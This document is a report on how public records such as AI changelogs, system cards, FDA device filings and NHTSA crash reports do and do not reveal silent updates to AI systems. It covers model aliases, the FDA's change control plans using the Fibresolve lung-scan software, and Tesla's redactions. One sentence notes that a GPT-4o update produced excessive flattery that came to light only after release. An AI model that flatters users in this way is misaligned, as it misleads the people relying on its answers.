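# What public regulatory filings can and cannot reveal about how AI systems change

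## What counts as a change to an AI system, and which public records describe it

Companies keep changing AI systems after they release them. People outside the company learn of these changes mostly from public documents: filings that regulators require, developers' changelogs for customers, and system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities, safety tests and limits. These documents vary widely in how much they reveal. Changes are hard to track partly because a company can replace the underlying system while keeping the product's name.

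One example is "deepseek-chat", the name programmers used from May 2024 to reach the chat model of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On 24 March 2025 the company put a new version behind the name, and the score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 39.6 to 59.4. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists eleven versions that "deepseek-chat" stood for in just under two years. A program that used the name could have run on all eleven, and received different answers, without any change to its code.

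DeepSeek announced those switches. Other changes reach users with no announcement, or with one too vague to act on.

### The parts that can change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes into three layers: the model, the system around it, and the surface through which people access it.

The model consists of its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that it uses to turn an input into an output. Training sets these numbers, and retraining changes them. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek replaced the model behind "deepseek-v4-flash" with one of the same architecture and size. It had redone only the post-training, the late stage of training that shapes how a model follows instructions and carries out tasks. DeepSeek made the change in its API, through which other people's software sends requests, but did not change the models in its own app and website.

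A company can also alter weights without training, through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits and so at lower precision. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 50 at 4 bits, so it can run on fewer chips. Because 4 bits can represent only sixteen values, the weights must be rounded, and enough small rounding errors can change an answer. Customers seldom hear about quantization. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven hosting companies, which run other developers' models for a fee, and only Together AI stated the precision at which it serves each model. It runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format. Groq, a competitor, serves the same model but does not disclose the precision.

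The system layer is everything around the weights that shapes an answer: safety filters, tools such as web search, the router that decides which model handles a request, and the amount of reasoning the model does before it replies. It also includes the system prompt, instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that users normally don't see. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revises the prompt in its apps from time to time and publishes part of the result. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, some chats use the public version when web search is off. Chats with web search on use other versions, which the company does not publish, and none of these revisions apply to the API.

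That last point is why the surface matters. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked several chatbots to rate the scientific reliability of a passage of ethnonationalist pseudo-science from 0 to 100. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 returned 25 in all twenty runs through the API. On Claude's website, under the same model name, it refused to give a rating in all fifteen runs. The researchers typed the web prompts by hand and could not control the website's settings, so the cause is unknown, but the difference is unlikely to be chance. Testing only the API would have missed the refusals that ordinary users saw on the website.

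### Why one question can get two answers

Some differences have nothing to do with an update. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one; Anthropic's *Glossary* puts the average for Claude at about 3.5 English characters. At each step the model gives every candidate token *i* a score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

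*T* is the sampling temperature. *GenAI and GraphRAG*, a course from the database company Neo4j, gives an example with three candidate words. At a temperature of 1, "spaceman" has a 66.5% chance, "toy" 24.5% and "friend" 9.0%. At 0.5 the chances are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and at 2 they are 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. The ranking stays the same, but the software picks a lower-ranked word more often as the temperature rises. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the top-ranked word.

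A model at temperature zero should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, which are larger when more people are using the system. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round at each step, the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. If two possible next tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

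One changed answer is therefore weak evidence of an update. A tester needs many answers from before and after the suspected update, and some idea of how much the model's answers vary without one. Providers can make this harder. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature or return token probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* at the launch.

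### Aliases, snapshots and silent updates

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the developer can move from one snapshot to another. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI moved the alias "gpt-realtime-mini" to a snapshot dated 15 December 2025 and gave the exact name of the October snapshot for customers who wanted to stay on it. OpenAI's entry for the change therefore shows which snapshot the alias pointed to before and after the move.

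"chat-latest", the alias for the model that ChatGPT currently uses, is much harder to track. OpenAI introduced it on 5 May 2026 and recorded updates on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, but none of those entries gives a dated identifier for the new model. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page, where a customer would look for a fixed version, lists only "chat-latest" itself.

The form of a name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers between the two. A name can also change from one type to the other. When DeepSeek retired V4 Flash in September 2026, it began sending requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" to V4.1 Flash, for compatibility.

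Even a true snapshot fixes only the model's weights and leaves much of the system layer free to change. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights under an identifier never change, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can, occasionally with minor differences in behaviour.

A silent update is a change that affects users but that the developer has not publicly tied to a named version and a date. This definition, which follows Abraham and Bucknall, does not require new weights, so an undisclosed change to a safety filter qualifies. Unlike in everyday usage, a change the company has announced can still count as silent if the announcement lacks a named version or a date. The "chat-latest" entries have a date but no fixed version, so they meet only one of the two requirements.

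### Who writes the records, and when

A company writes a regulatory filing because a law or a regulator requires one, and the regulator is its main reader. The public may get all of the document, part of it or none. The law defines which events trigger a filing, such as a crash, a recall, the end of a financial quarter or a large enough change to the system. How large the change must be differs from law to law. According to *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), the EU's AI Act requires a fresh assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical devices that use machine learning set out in advance which changes they expect to make and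 how they will test them. Under both regimes, many changes can happen without a new filing, including some that matter to users. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that retraining can stay within the limits of the original assessment and still alter how a clinician should read the output.

Developers write changelogs, or release notes, for customers, especially programmers whose software might break. No outside event compels an entry, so the developer decides what customers need to know. Entries tend to cover launches, prices and retirements. Of OpenAI's nineteen entries for October 2026, only the one on "chat-latest" records a different model behind an existing name. Abraham and Bucknall found the same imbalance across the industry. Eight of nine developers kept a public changelog, but fewer than half documented how the behavior of existing models changed with each version.

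A system card (some developers say "model card") has a more mixed readership of researchers, business customers, journalists and officials. Developers usually publish one when they launch a major model, so it describes the system at about the time of release. Whether it still describes what users get six months later depends on what the company has done since. To check, outsiders need a chain of custody, meaning a link they can verify between the model the developer evaluated and the model it now serves. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, which rates disclosure practices, found no developer that provides a complete one.

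Readers need four facts from any record: whether the system changed, when it changed, which part changed, and how the change affected behaviour. Records often supply only some of these. DeepSeek's entry for 31 July 2026 covers all four, since it gives a date, the part that changed (the post-training) and a set of test scores, although the scores are the company's own and it printed none for the preview version beside them. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had repaired a fault in the way GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encode images. The fault had made both models worse at interpreting pictures, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The report is clear enough about the date of the repair and the faulty part, but it gives no figures for the size of the effect.

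By contrast, outside tests tend to be better at showing when a system's behavior changed than which part of the system changed. Scarso and colleagues measured a large jump in the scores that the chatbot Grok gave on its website, and dated it to within a few days in early November 2025. Their only evidence of which part had changed was a social media post, shared by Elon Musk, about Grok's system prompts.

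### How a record can fall short

Sometimes a company has no duty to report a change, because the change falls below the legal threshold or no law covers that kind of system. In other cases the company reports the change to the regulator in confidence. The public sees no filing in either case, so the two are easy to confuse from outside.

Redaction leaves more of a trace, because the document is public with passages removed and a reader can tell that information exists and roughly what it concerns. A report can also be late or missing. This is a breach of duty if the law set a deadline that has passed, and establishing that requires reading the law as well as searching the archive.

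The remaining defect is that nobody can tie a document to the version in use, which is easy to overlook when the document is complete and on time. For example, a safety evaluation may name a product family when the company has served several snapshots under that name. The results may be accurate for one of those snapshots, but readers can't tell which.

None of these gaps is enough to show strategic omission, which means leaving information out because disclosing it would harm the discloser. That is a claim about motive, and there are usually more ordinary explanations to rule out. The law may not have required disclosure. The company may have judged the change too small to mention. Some selection is reasonable, and Ferrario and Hatherley argue that notice of every update would overwhelm users with information they cannot use. They also note that the relevant information may never have existed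 in usable form, because nobody logged it. A developer may not know what its own change did, as with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, whose excessive flattery became plain only after release. A company may also withhold details of a new safety filter because they would help people get around it.

A gap in published test scores reveals little about its cause, as an entry from DeepSeek shows. On 10 September 2026 the company published nineteen test scores for V4.1 Flash, including three from tests of cybersecurity skill (CyberGym, SEC-Bench Pro and ExploitGym). On 17 October it put an updated version behind the same API name and published eleven scores, none of them from those three tests. The scores may have fallen, DeepSeek may not have run the tests again, or it may have run them and preferred not to advertise a better hacking tool. Internal messages about the choice, or testimony from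 the people who made it, could show which explanation is right. Rerunning the three tests on both versions would show whether the scores fell, but not why DeepSeek left them out.

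## Medical devices: what FDA records show about software updates

A company that sells diagnostic software in the United States has less freedom than DeepSeek had to choose which test scores to publish, because it usually needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling, and the agency publishes part of the evidence. Four of the FDA's public records cover AI: a list of authorized devices, summaries of the evidence behind each authorization, a database of malfunctions and injuries, and a database of recalls. These records describe a device fairly well as it was when the FDA authorized it, but show much less about how the maker has changed the software since.

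### The device list and the summaries

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* is a fast-growing public list of AI products that companies may market in the United States. *FDA AI Search* (Kavishwar and Lotter, 2026) counted 1,247 entries in July 2025. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,500 by June 2026, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) gives 1,614 for the 4 September 2026 update.

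Each entry represents one authorization, not one version of the software. It names the company, the device and the FDA panel that reviewed it, and links to a database page with the dates the FDA received and decided on the application. If the company later releases new versions without applying again, the entry does not change.

The FDA has also described the list as not exhaustive, and *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025) notes that the agency did not update it between September 2024 and July 2025. A device may be missing only because the FDA hasn't added it yet.

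The summaries contain far more, and their form depends on the device's route to market. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. New types of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification, while the riskiest devices need premarket approval. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reviews the public summaries of all 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, of which 159 took the 510(k) route and nine the De Novo route. The FDA is supposed to issue a decision summary with every De Novo classification, but FDA Law Blog's *Long Time Passing* (2024) suggests that summaries were missing.

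A summary normally describes the device, its intended use and the tests behind the authorization. The most useful figures for judging later whether an update made a diagnostic tool better or worse are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the device flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the device does not flag. Only 49 of the 168 summaries gave both. These measures don't apply to some devices, but when a diagnostic tool's summary omits them, there is no public baseline for the next version.

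Information about versions is rarer still. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six aspects of trustworthy AI. One was traceability, which covers version control, logging and records of where the data and model came from. They found evidence of it in 43 summaries, which they report as 8.3% of the 519 they analysed in full. They had dropped the other 586 for lack of relevant evidence, so the share of all 1,105 is about 4%. Reporting on the six aspects together did not improve significantly over the five years.

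The FDA may have asked for information that doesn't appear in its public summaries. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, point out that what a company submits, what the FDA evaluates and what the public sees are different, and that legal and confidentiality limits keep much of the material out of the summary. Kavishwar and Lotter found entire submissions for about 1% of the devices, which the FDA had released under the Freedom of Information Act with the proprietary parts redacted.

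### What happens when the maker changes the algorithm

The maker of a 510(k) device can change its software in three ways, only one of which produces a new public filing. All three appear in a clearance letter that the FDA (2025) sent to Imvaria, the maker of the lung-scan program Fibresolve.

A company must submit a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to a device's intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The FDA then reviews the changed device and publishes a new entry with a date and, usually, a new summary.

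If a change falls below that threshold, the manufacturer must still review it, approve it and document it in its own files under the FDA's quality rules, but it sends no new submission and nothing appears in public. The manufacturer makes the first judgment about whether a change "could" have a significant effect, with the help of FDA guidance. If a device needed a new submission and the manufacturer didn't make one, the device is legally considered adulterated and misbranded.

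The rules require more paperwork for devices with premarket approval. Their makers must file a supplement for changes that affect safety or effectiveness, and these supplements give some idea of how often the devices change. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counts 53,315 supplements for 1,678 devices, or about 32 each.

The third route is the predetermined change control plan, or PCCP, which the FDA reviews along with the device. Any later change that stays within the plan needs no new submission, even if it is large enough that it would otherwise have required one. A plan has three parts:

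- The description of modifications lists the changes the maker expects to make, such as retraining on new data or accepting a new kind of input. It also states whether each change will happen automatically or by hand, and whether it will be the same everywhere or differ between sites.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect and manage data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed acceptance criteria, and deliver the update to users.
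- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and considers what happens when several changes accumulate.

If a plan allows different changes at different sites, two hospitals could run different software under the same product name and FDA authorization, and both would be within the rules. Anyone tracking versions therefore couldn't rely on the name and authorization to identify the software at a given hospital.

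The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Carvalho and colleagues, the FDA recommends that the public summary cover the planned modifications, the testing methods, the performance a modification must reach before release, and how users will be told about it. After an update, the labelling should explain what changed and why, which data the maker used, and how the device now performs, and it should include a version history. Outside researchers would want this information, but labelling is written for the device's users, and Afdideh and colleagues stress that the guidance is not binding.

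Few devices had such plans in 2024. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 summaries (16.7%), and 15 of the 28 were for radiology devices. Carvalho and colleagues counted only 15 AI devices with a plan in all years through the end of 2024. The two counts are hard to reconcile, but the higher one is probably more reliable because it comes from a manual reading of every summary in the cohort. The FDA's database page for a device now has a field for such plans. The entry for the Fibresolve submission is "Yes", which shows that the agency authorized a plan but not whether the maker has used it.

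### Fibresolve, an update made under a plan

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". The FDA first authorized it in 2024 through the De Novo route, and on 7 November 2025 cleared it again as "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", meaning with a predetermined change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, July 2026) compared the original software with a version 2 developed under that plan. Joshua Reicher, chief executive of Fibresolve's manufacturer, Imvaria, is a co-author.

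| | FDA's public record | Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software change? | Imvaria may change it | Yes, from version 1 to version 2 |
| When? | Plan cleared 7 November 2025; no release date for an update | No release date; study published 30 July 2026 |
| Which part? | Three permitted kinds of change: architecture, training data, extra inputs | A second neural network, which also uses age, sex and lung capacity |
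| With what effect? | Performance must be "non-inferior"; no margin and no results for an update | Sensitivity 41.0% to 44.6%, specificity 86.6% to 88.0%; margin of ten percentage points |

Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 keeps version 1's network and adds a vision transformer, a type of model that divides the scan into patches and weighs how each patch relates to all the others. The new network also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath in. If those details are missing, the software uses version 1 instead. This happened for 29 of the 300 patients in the study, so a clinic using version 2 can still get version 1's result for some patients.

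The study ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 found 37 of the 83 and version 1 found 34. Among the 217 patients without the disease, version 2 raised 26 false alarms and version 1 raised 29. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, so these totals imply that the update corrected eight wrong answers and introduced two new errors. A split of eight to two could well be due to chance, and the study reports no statistically significant difference.

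A more important disclosure is how large a drop in accuracy the plan would allow. In a non-inferiority test, the new version passes if the data rule out a drop larger than a set margin, which for Imvaria was ten percentage points. Version 2 passed comfortably on sensitivity, with an estimated gain of 3.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1. But a version with an estimated loss of 3 points and an interval from a loss of 8 to a gain of 2 would also have passed. Someone who read only the FDA's summary would see the word "non-inferior" but couldn't tell that such a version would pass. The summary also says the comparison is with the "prior version", so small losses could in principle add up over several updates, although each version must also meet the standards of the original clearance.

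The study and the FDA's documents differ on when the plan began. According to Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, it was part of the original De Novo authorization. However, the FDA's summary of that decision, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, doesn't mention a plan, and the 2025 summary presents the plan as the new element in the second submission. The FDA's dates are more likely to be right. The difference would matter if Imvaria had put version 2 into clinical use before November 2025, but neither source gives a release date, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

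The comparison of versions 1 and 2 also doesn't settle the FDA's doubts about the device. The De Novo summary is unusually frank for an authorization document. In it, the agency disagreed with the original study's main endpoints, called the use of different comparators for sensitivity and specificity "not statistically sound", and found only "a small probable benefit". It also worried that the test scans, which dated from 2005 to 2018, might not represent modern equipment, and it required a further study on modern scans after release. The comparison of the two versions used the same 300 old cases, so it is reasonable evidence that the update did little harm on those scans, but it provides little evidence of how either version performs on a new scanner.

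Nothing here suggests that Imvaria breached a duty. The plan exists so that the company can make such changes without filing again, and the law did not require it to publish its comparison in a journal. If it had not published, the public record would have shown that Imvaria was allowed to change the software, but not that it had done so.

### Adverse-event reports

If an update makes a device dangerous, the evidence might turn up in MAUDE, the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events to it. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five if the problem calls for urgent action to protect public health. Doctors and patients may also report voluntarily.

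*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked the database to the FDA's clearance files to assemble a dataset of 823 AI devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Most came from two products, DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor and a laboratory system that identifies microbes.

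The labels on the reports were often misleading. Both reports that the database classes as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, and the text of both indicates that the device was not to blame. One injury report described a heart analysis that had wrongly come back negative, but the company's investigation traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. Missing dates are a worse problem for a study of updates. The event date was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with about 22% for medical devices in general. Even if the maker had published the date of a new release, anyone looking for a jump in malfunctions after it could not place nearly a third of the events before or after the release.

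Some losses of accuracy never produce a report. For example, version 1 of Fibresolve missed 18 of 40 patients with the disease on the thinner CT slices for which the FDA authorized it. Suppose a later version missed 22. The four additional patients would get the answer "Inconclusive", as the other 18 did, and the labelling already warns that the device cannot rule out the disease. A doctor who sees one patient at a time would see no malfunction, because the decline is visible only in the total.

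Babic and colleagues make the same argument about devices that give probabilities. If a device puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80% and the patient is healthy, the estimate may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated. This error is visible only across the whole group, but MAUDE collects reports one event at a time.

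Accuracy can also fall when the software hasn't changed. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because a hospital starts to see older patients or buys a new scanner. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the disease changes, so the same scan or blood result no longer means quite what it did in the training data. Neither is an adverse event under the reporting rules. With enough data, at least covariate shift is easy to detect. Afdideh and colleagues tested how well a detector could distinguish between batches of patient records from two hospitals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, it scored 0.82 with batches of 25 patients and 1.00 with batches of 100 or more. But the test requires the hospitals' own records, which a reader of MAUDE doesn't have.

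### Why the reports give no failure rates

Even a perfect set of reports would leave out how often people use each device. The number of reports that reach MAUDE depends on three quantities:

reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

Researchers want to know how an update changes a device's failure rate, but the FDA database gives only the number of reports, which is the product of the number of devices in use, the failure rate, and the share of failures that users report. If a device had ten reports in the three months before an update and twenty in the three months after, the update may have doubled the failure rate. It is equally possible that twice as many hospitals had bought the device, or that a warning letter had prompted users to report problems they used to ignore.

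The same problem makes comparisons between products unreliable. DarioHealth's monitor had 275 reports, many of them due to user error, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. A hospital platform for monitoring heart rates had two, both describing failures to send emergency alerts to the right people. Babic and colleagues decline to conclude that DarioHealth's monitor is worse, and suggest that some companies may have many reports because they are conscientious about reporting.

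They propose a different kind of report, in which manufacturers would tell the FDA every three months if they had significantly updated the training data or if the conditions in which people use the device had substantially changed. This would not supply the missing usage counts, but it would give outsiders dates to compare with the other reports.

### Recalls

A recall is better evidence, because a company or the FDA has concluded that something needs correcting. The correction can be a software update. Since customers need to know which units to fix, a recall notice is the FDA record most likely to identify a faulty software version.

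Recalls of AI devices are fairly rare. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 903 devices the FDA had authorized by August 2024, 43 (4.8%) had been recalled. Half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorization. That is long enough for several updates, so the recalled software may differ from the version the FDA reviewed.

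Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of those with one. These rates are based on few recalls, 17 in the first group and 13 in the second, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In a statistical model that adjusted for other differences between the devices, those with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no difference. The clearest result was that products combining software with hardware had 4.45 times the recall risk of software alone, with a plausible range of 1.92 to 10.66.

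The team matched each device to its MAUDE reports and to safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. They found neither for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some matches may have failed because names differed, but the result suggests that adverse-event reports give no warning of many recalls.

The study treats each device as a single unit from authorization onwards, so it can't show whether an update caused a fault, fixed it or was unrelated to it. That would require comparing the recalls with a list of software releases, which the FDA doesn't publish.

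### How the FDA compares, and the case against publishing more

The FDA's public record is good by international standards. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) compares the databases of 20 regulators as they stood in May 2025. The FDA and its Japanese counterpart were among the very few that published anything about the clinical studies behind an authorization. Several regulators had no public database of devices, and the British database could leave out a device's name. The FDA also keeps a separate list of AI devices, while most of the other databases don't label them.

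Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, goes further and rates the FDA's accountability as "strong", the best result among six arrangements for governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and frontier developers' voluntary commitments. He gives this rating because the FDA publishes decision summaries and adverse events, companies have to answer to it, and it can force changes to labelling or take a product off the market. These are one person's ratings, but the Fibresolve summary supports him, since it includes the FDA's verdict that the main test was statistically unsound. Chatbot developers write their own system cards, which are unlikely to include such a verdict from a regulator.

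Still, the powers Rost describes belong to the FDA, and they do little to help outsiders follow a device from one version to the next. Ong and colleagues had this problem when reviewing AI devices for eye disease. Products had changed names between the clinical study and the authorization, or from one country to another. Even after working out a product's history, the team often found it difficult to judge how far evidence from an early version applied to the current one. They wrote to the manufacturers, with mixed results.

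Manufacturers have two main arguments against publishing more. The first is trade secrecy. Companies may regard the evidence they give to regulators as commercially sensitive, and Imvaria's own study describes the full architecture, training procedure and data preparation as proprietary. This is a fair objection to releasing whole submissions, because a competitor could learn a good deal from details of how a company selects and labels its scans. Lui and Wang suggest that regulators could protect such details by publishing ranges and aggregated figures instead.

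The second argument is about burden. The FDA took a median of 162 days to decide on the AI devices it authorized in 2024, and 372 days for those on the De Novo route. If every retraining meant another wait that long, hospitals would spend months using software that the maker already knew how to improve. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues make this case for PCCPs, and it is strong, though it comes from a company that benefits. More reporting would also cost money, and Babic and colleagues already suspect that some current reporting burdens manufacturers without providing much information about AI.

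Both arguments are much weaker against a public log that lists only version numbers, release dates and a line on what changed. Such a log would require no FDA review before release, and companies already have to document changes in their own files. It would also reveal very little. Imvaria has published the type of network it added, the three inputs, the share of training cases that included them and the accuracy of both versions, all of which would be more useful to a competitor than the date version 2 went into service.

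## Automated vehicles: crash reports and recall filings

From 2021 to 2025, the US regulator asked companies to include the version number of the software in use in crash reports for automated vehicles, a detail the FDA's records lack. The regulator now asks only for the name of the automation feature or version, and companies can ask it to keep even that confidential. Recall filings reveal much more about software changes, but a company has to file one only when its vehicles have a safety defect or break a safety standard.

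### Which crashes companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has collected these reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order binds only the companies it names (106 in May 2026) and covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, in some cases only in certain places or conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout. Tesla offers Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), in the cars it sells. It also runs a robotaxi service and reports crashes there under the rules for automated driving.

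Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, a crash can be reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. The other conditions depend on the type of system:

| Deadline | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Death, transport to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, except that a tow-away alone is not enough |
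| 15th of the following month | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, or with less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report required |

The amendment cut the number of reports in several ways. Before it, a robotaxi company had to report property damage of any value, and a tow-away alone made a Level 2 crash reportable. Several companies might also have had to report the same crash. Now one report is usually enough unless another company has materially different information.

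In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA responded to fourteen comments on renewing the order and made no further changes to it, although it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It declined to collect fleet mileage, saying the order is an early-warning system for defects, not a way of comparing companies. It also declined to ask how manufacturers deliver safety fixes, because recall filings already cover that.

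### What the version field shows

NHTSA's original 2021 form had one field for the hardware and software version numbers. The field definitions in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) show that the agency replaced it in 2023 with three fields, for the overall system, the hardware and the software. The 2025 amendment went back to a single field, "automation feature version", for a trade name or other designator, so a company can fill it in correctly without identifying a software release.

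Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a Waymo report from January 2026 that gives the version as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10". Platform Aeronaut's copies of a February report and an April report have the same label. If Waymo released new software in those months without changing the label, readers couldn't tell from these reports which crashes happened on the old software and which on the new.

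Crash dates cause a similar problem because NHTSA publishes only the month. If a company releases an update on the 15th, outsiders can't tell which of that month's crashes happened before it and which happened after. Waymo voluntarily publishes exact dates and zip codes in the downloads that accompany Waymo (2025), a set of release notes for its safety data.

### What Tesla and Waymo keep confidential

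The order lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version, the narrative, and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions for which the company designed the system). In the narrative, a company has to put brackets around the passages it wants to protect, and NHTSA asks for narrow claims.

According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, once a company properly files a confidentiality claim, the agency withholds the text until its chief counsel rules on the claim. The public file shows a redaction in the meantime, so a redaction is evidence that the company requested confidentiality, but not that NHTSA granted it.

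Before Tesla released all its robotaxi crash narratives in May 2026, Noah Washington, writing for Torque News, counted 697 incidents that Waymo had explained in full and 18 Tesla robotaxi reports with every narrative redacted. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* puts the number of released narratives at 17 and describes Tesla as the only operator of automated vehicles that had redacted its narratives completely. By July, Tesla had filed 22 robotaxi reports, according to Electrek (2026). At least some of the later narratives are public too. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September, about a robotaxi in Dallas that drove over a pothole at about 29 mph with two riders on board, one of whom reportedly sought medical care.

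The released narratives changed what outsiders could conclude about the software. In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, so the safety monitor in the car asked for help. A remote operator took over, turned left and drove up a kerb. A researcher with only the redacted report would probably have blamed the driving software for the collision, but the software's fault was getting stuck. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a second Austin crash in which a remote operator was driving. NHTSA's analysts also depend on narratives. In a February presentation, NHTSA (2026) used them and other fields, such as the area of damage, to sort 1,493 automated-driving crashes by type.

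Tesla still redacts its driver-assistance reports, which are far more numerous. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes for July 2026 alone, four of them fatal. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) matches the redacted reports to publicly known crashes to find out what happened in such cases.

One filing matches a crash in New Jersey on 22 August 2026, when a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed the driver of an oncoming SUV. The police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and no news report mentioned driver assistance. But in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla's filing gives the system's status as "Verified Engaged". This means that the system was on, or that someone had tried to turn it on, in the 30 seconds before the crash, but it doesn't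 establish that the system steered the car off the road. Lambert refers to the system only as "Autopilot/FSD", although these are different products. The version field could have shown which one it was.

In two other fatal crashes, Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla redacted the explanations. The public therefore can't tell whether the software stopped the cars or whether a recent update contributed.

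Tesla says it withholds the information because it is commercially confidential. In a lawsuit in which The Washington Post sought the redacted fields, the company argued in 2025 that rivals could use them to assess how well each version of its hardware and software performs. This is a real commercial interest, but safety researchers could use the same comparison to see whether an update had made the cars more dangerous. The argument is also weaker for narratives than for version numbers, since Waymo publishes its narratives and Tesla now does so for its robotaxis. Waymo has its own reason to be open, because it uses the crash data to compare its cars with human drivers.

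In its comments on renewing the order, Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, objected to the redacted narratives. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, but that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential. None of this shows that Tesla broke the rules. The order allows Tesla to claim confidentiality, and the chief counsel decides whether its claims are too broad.

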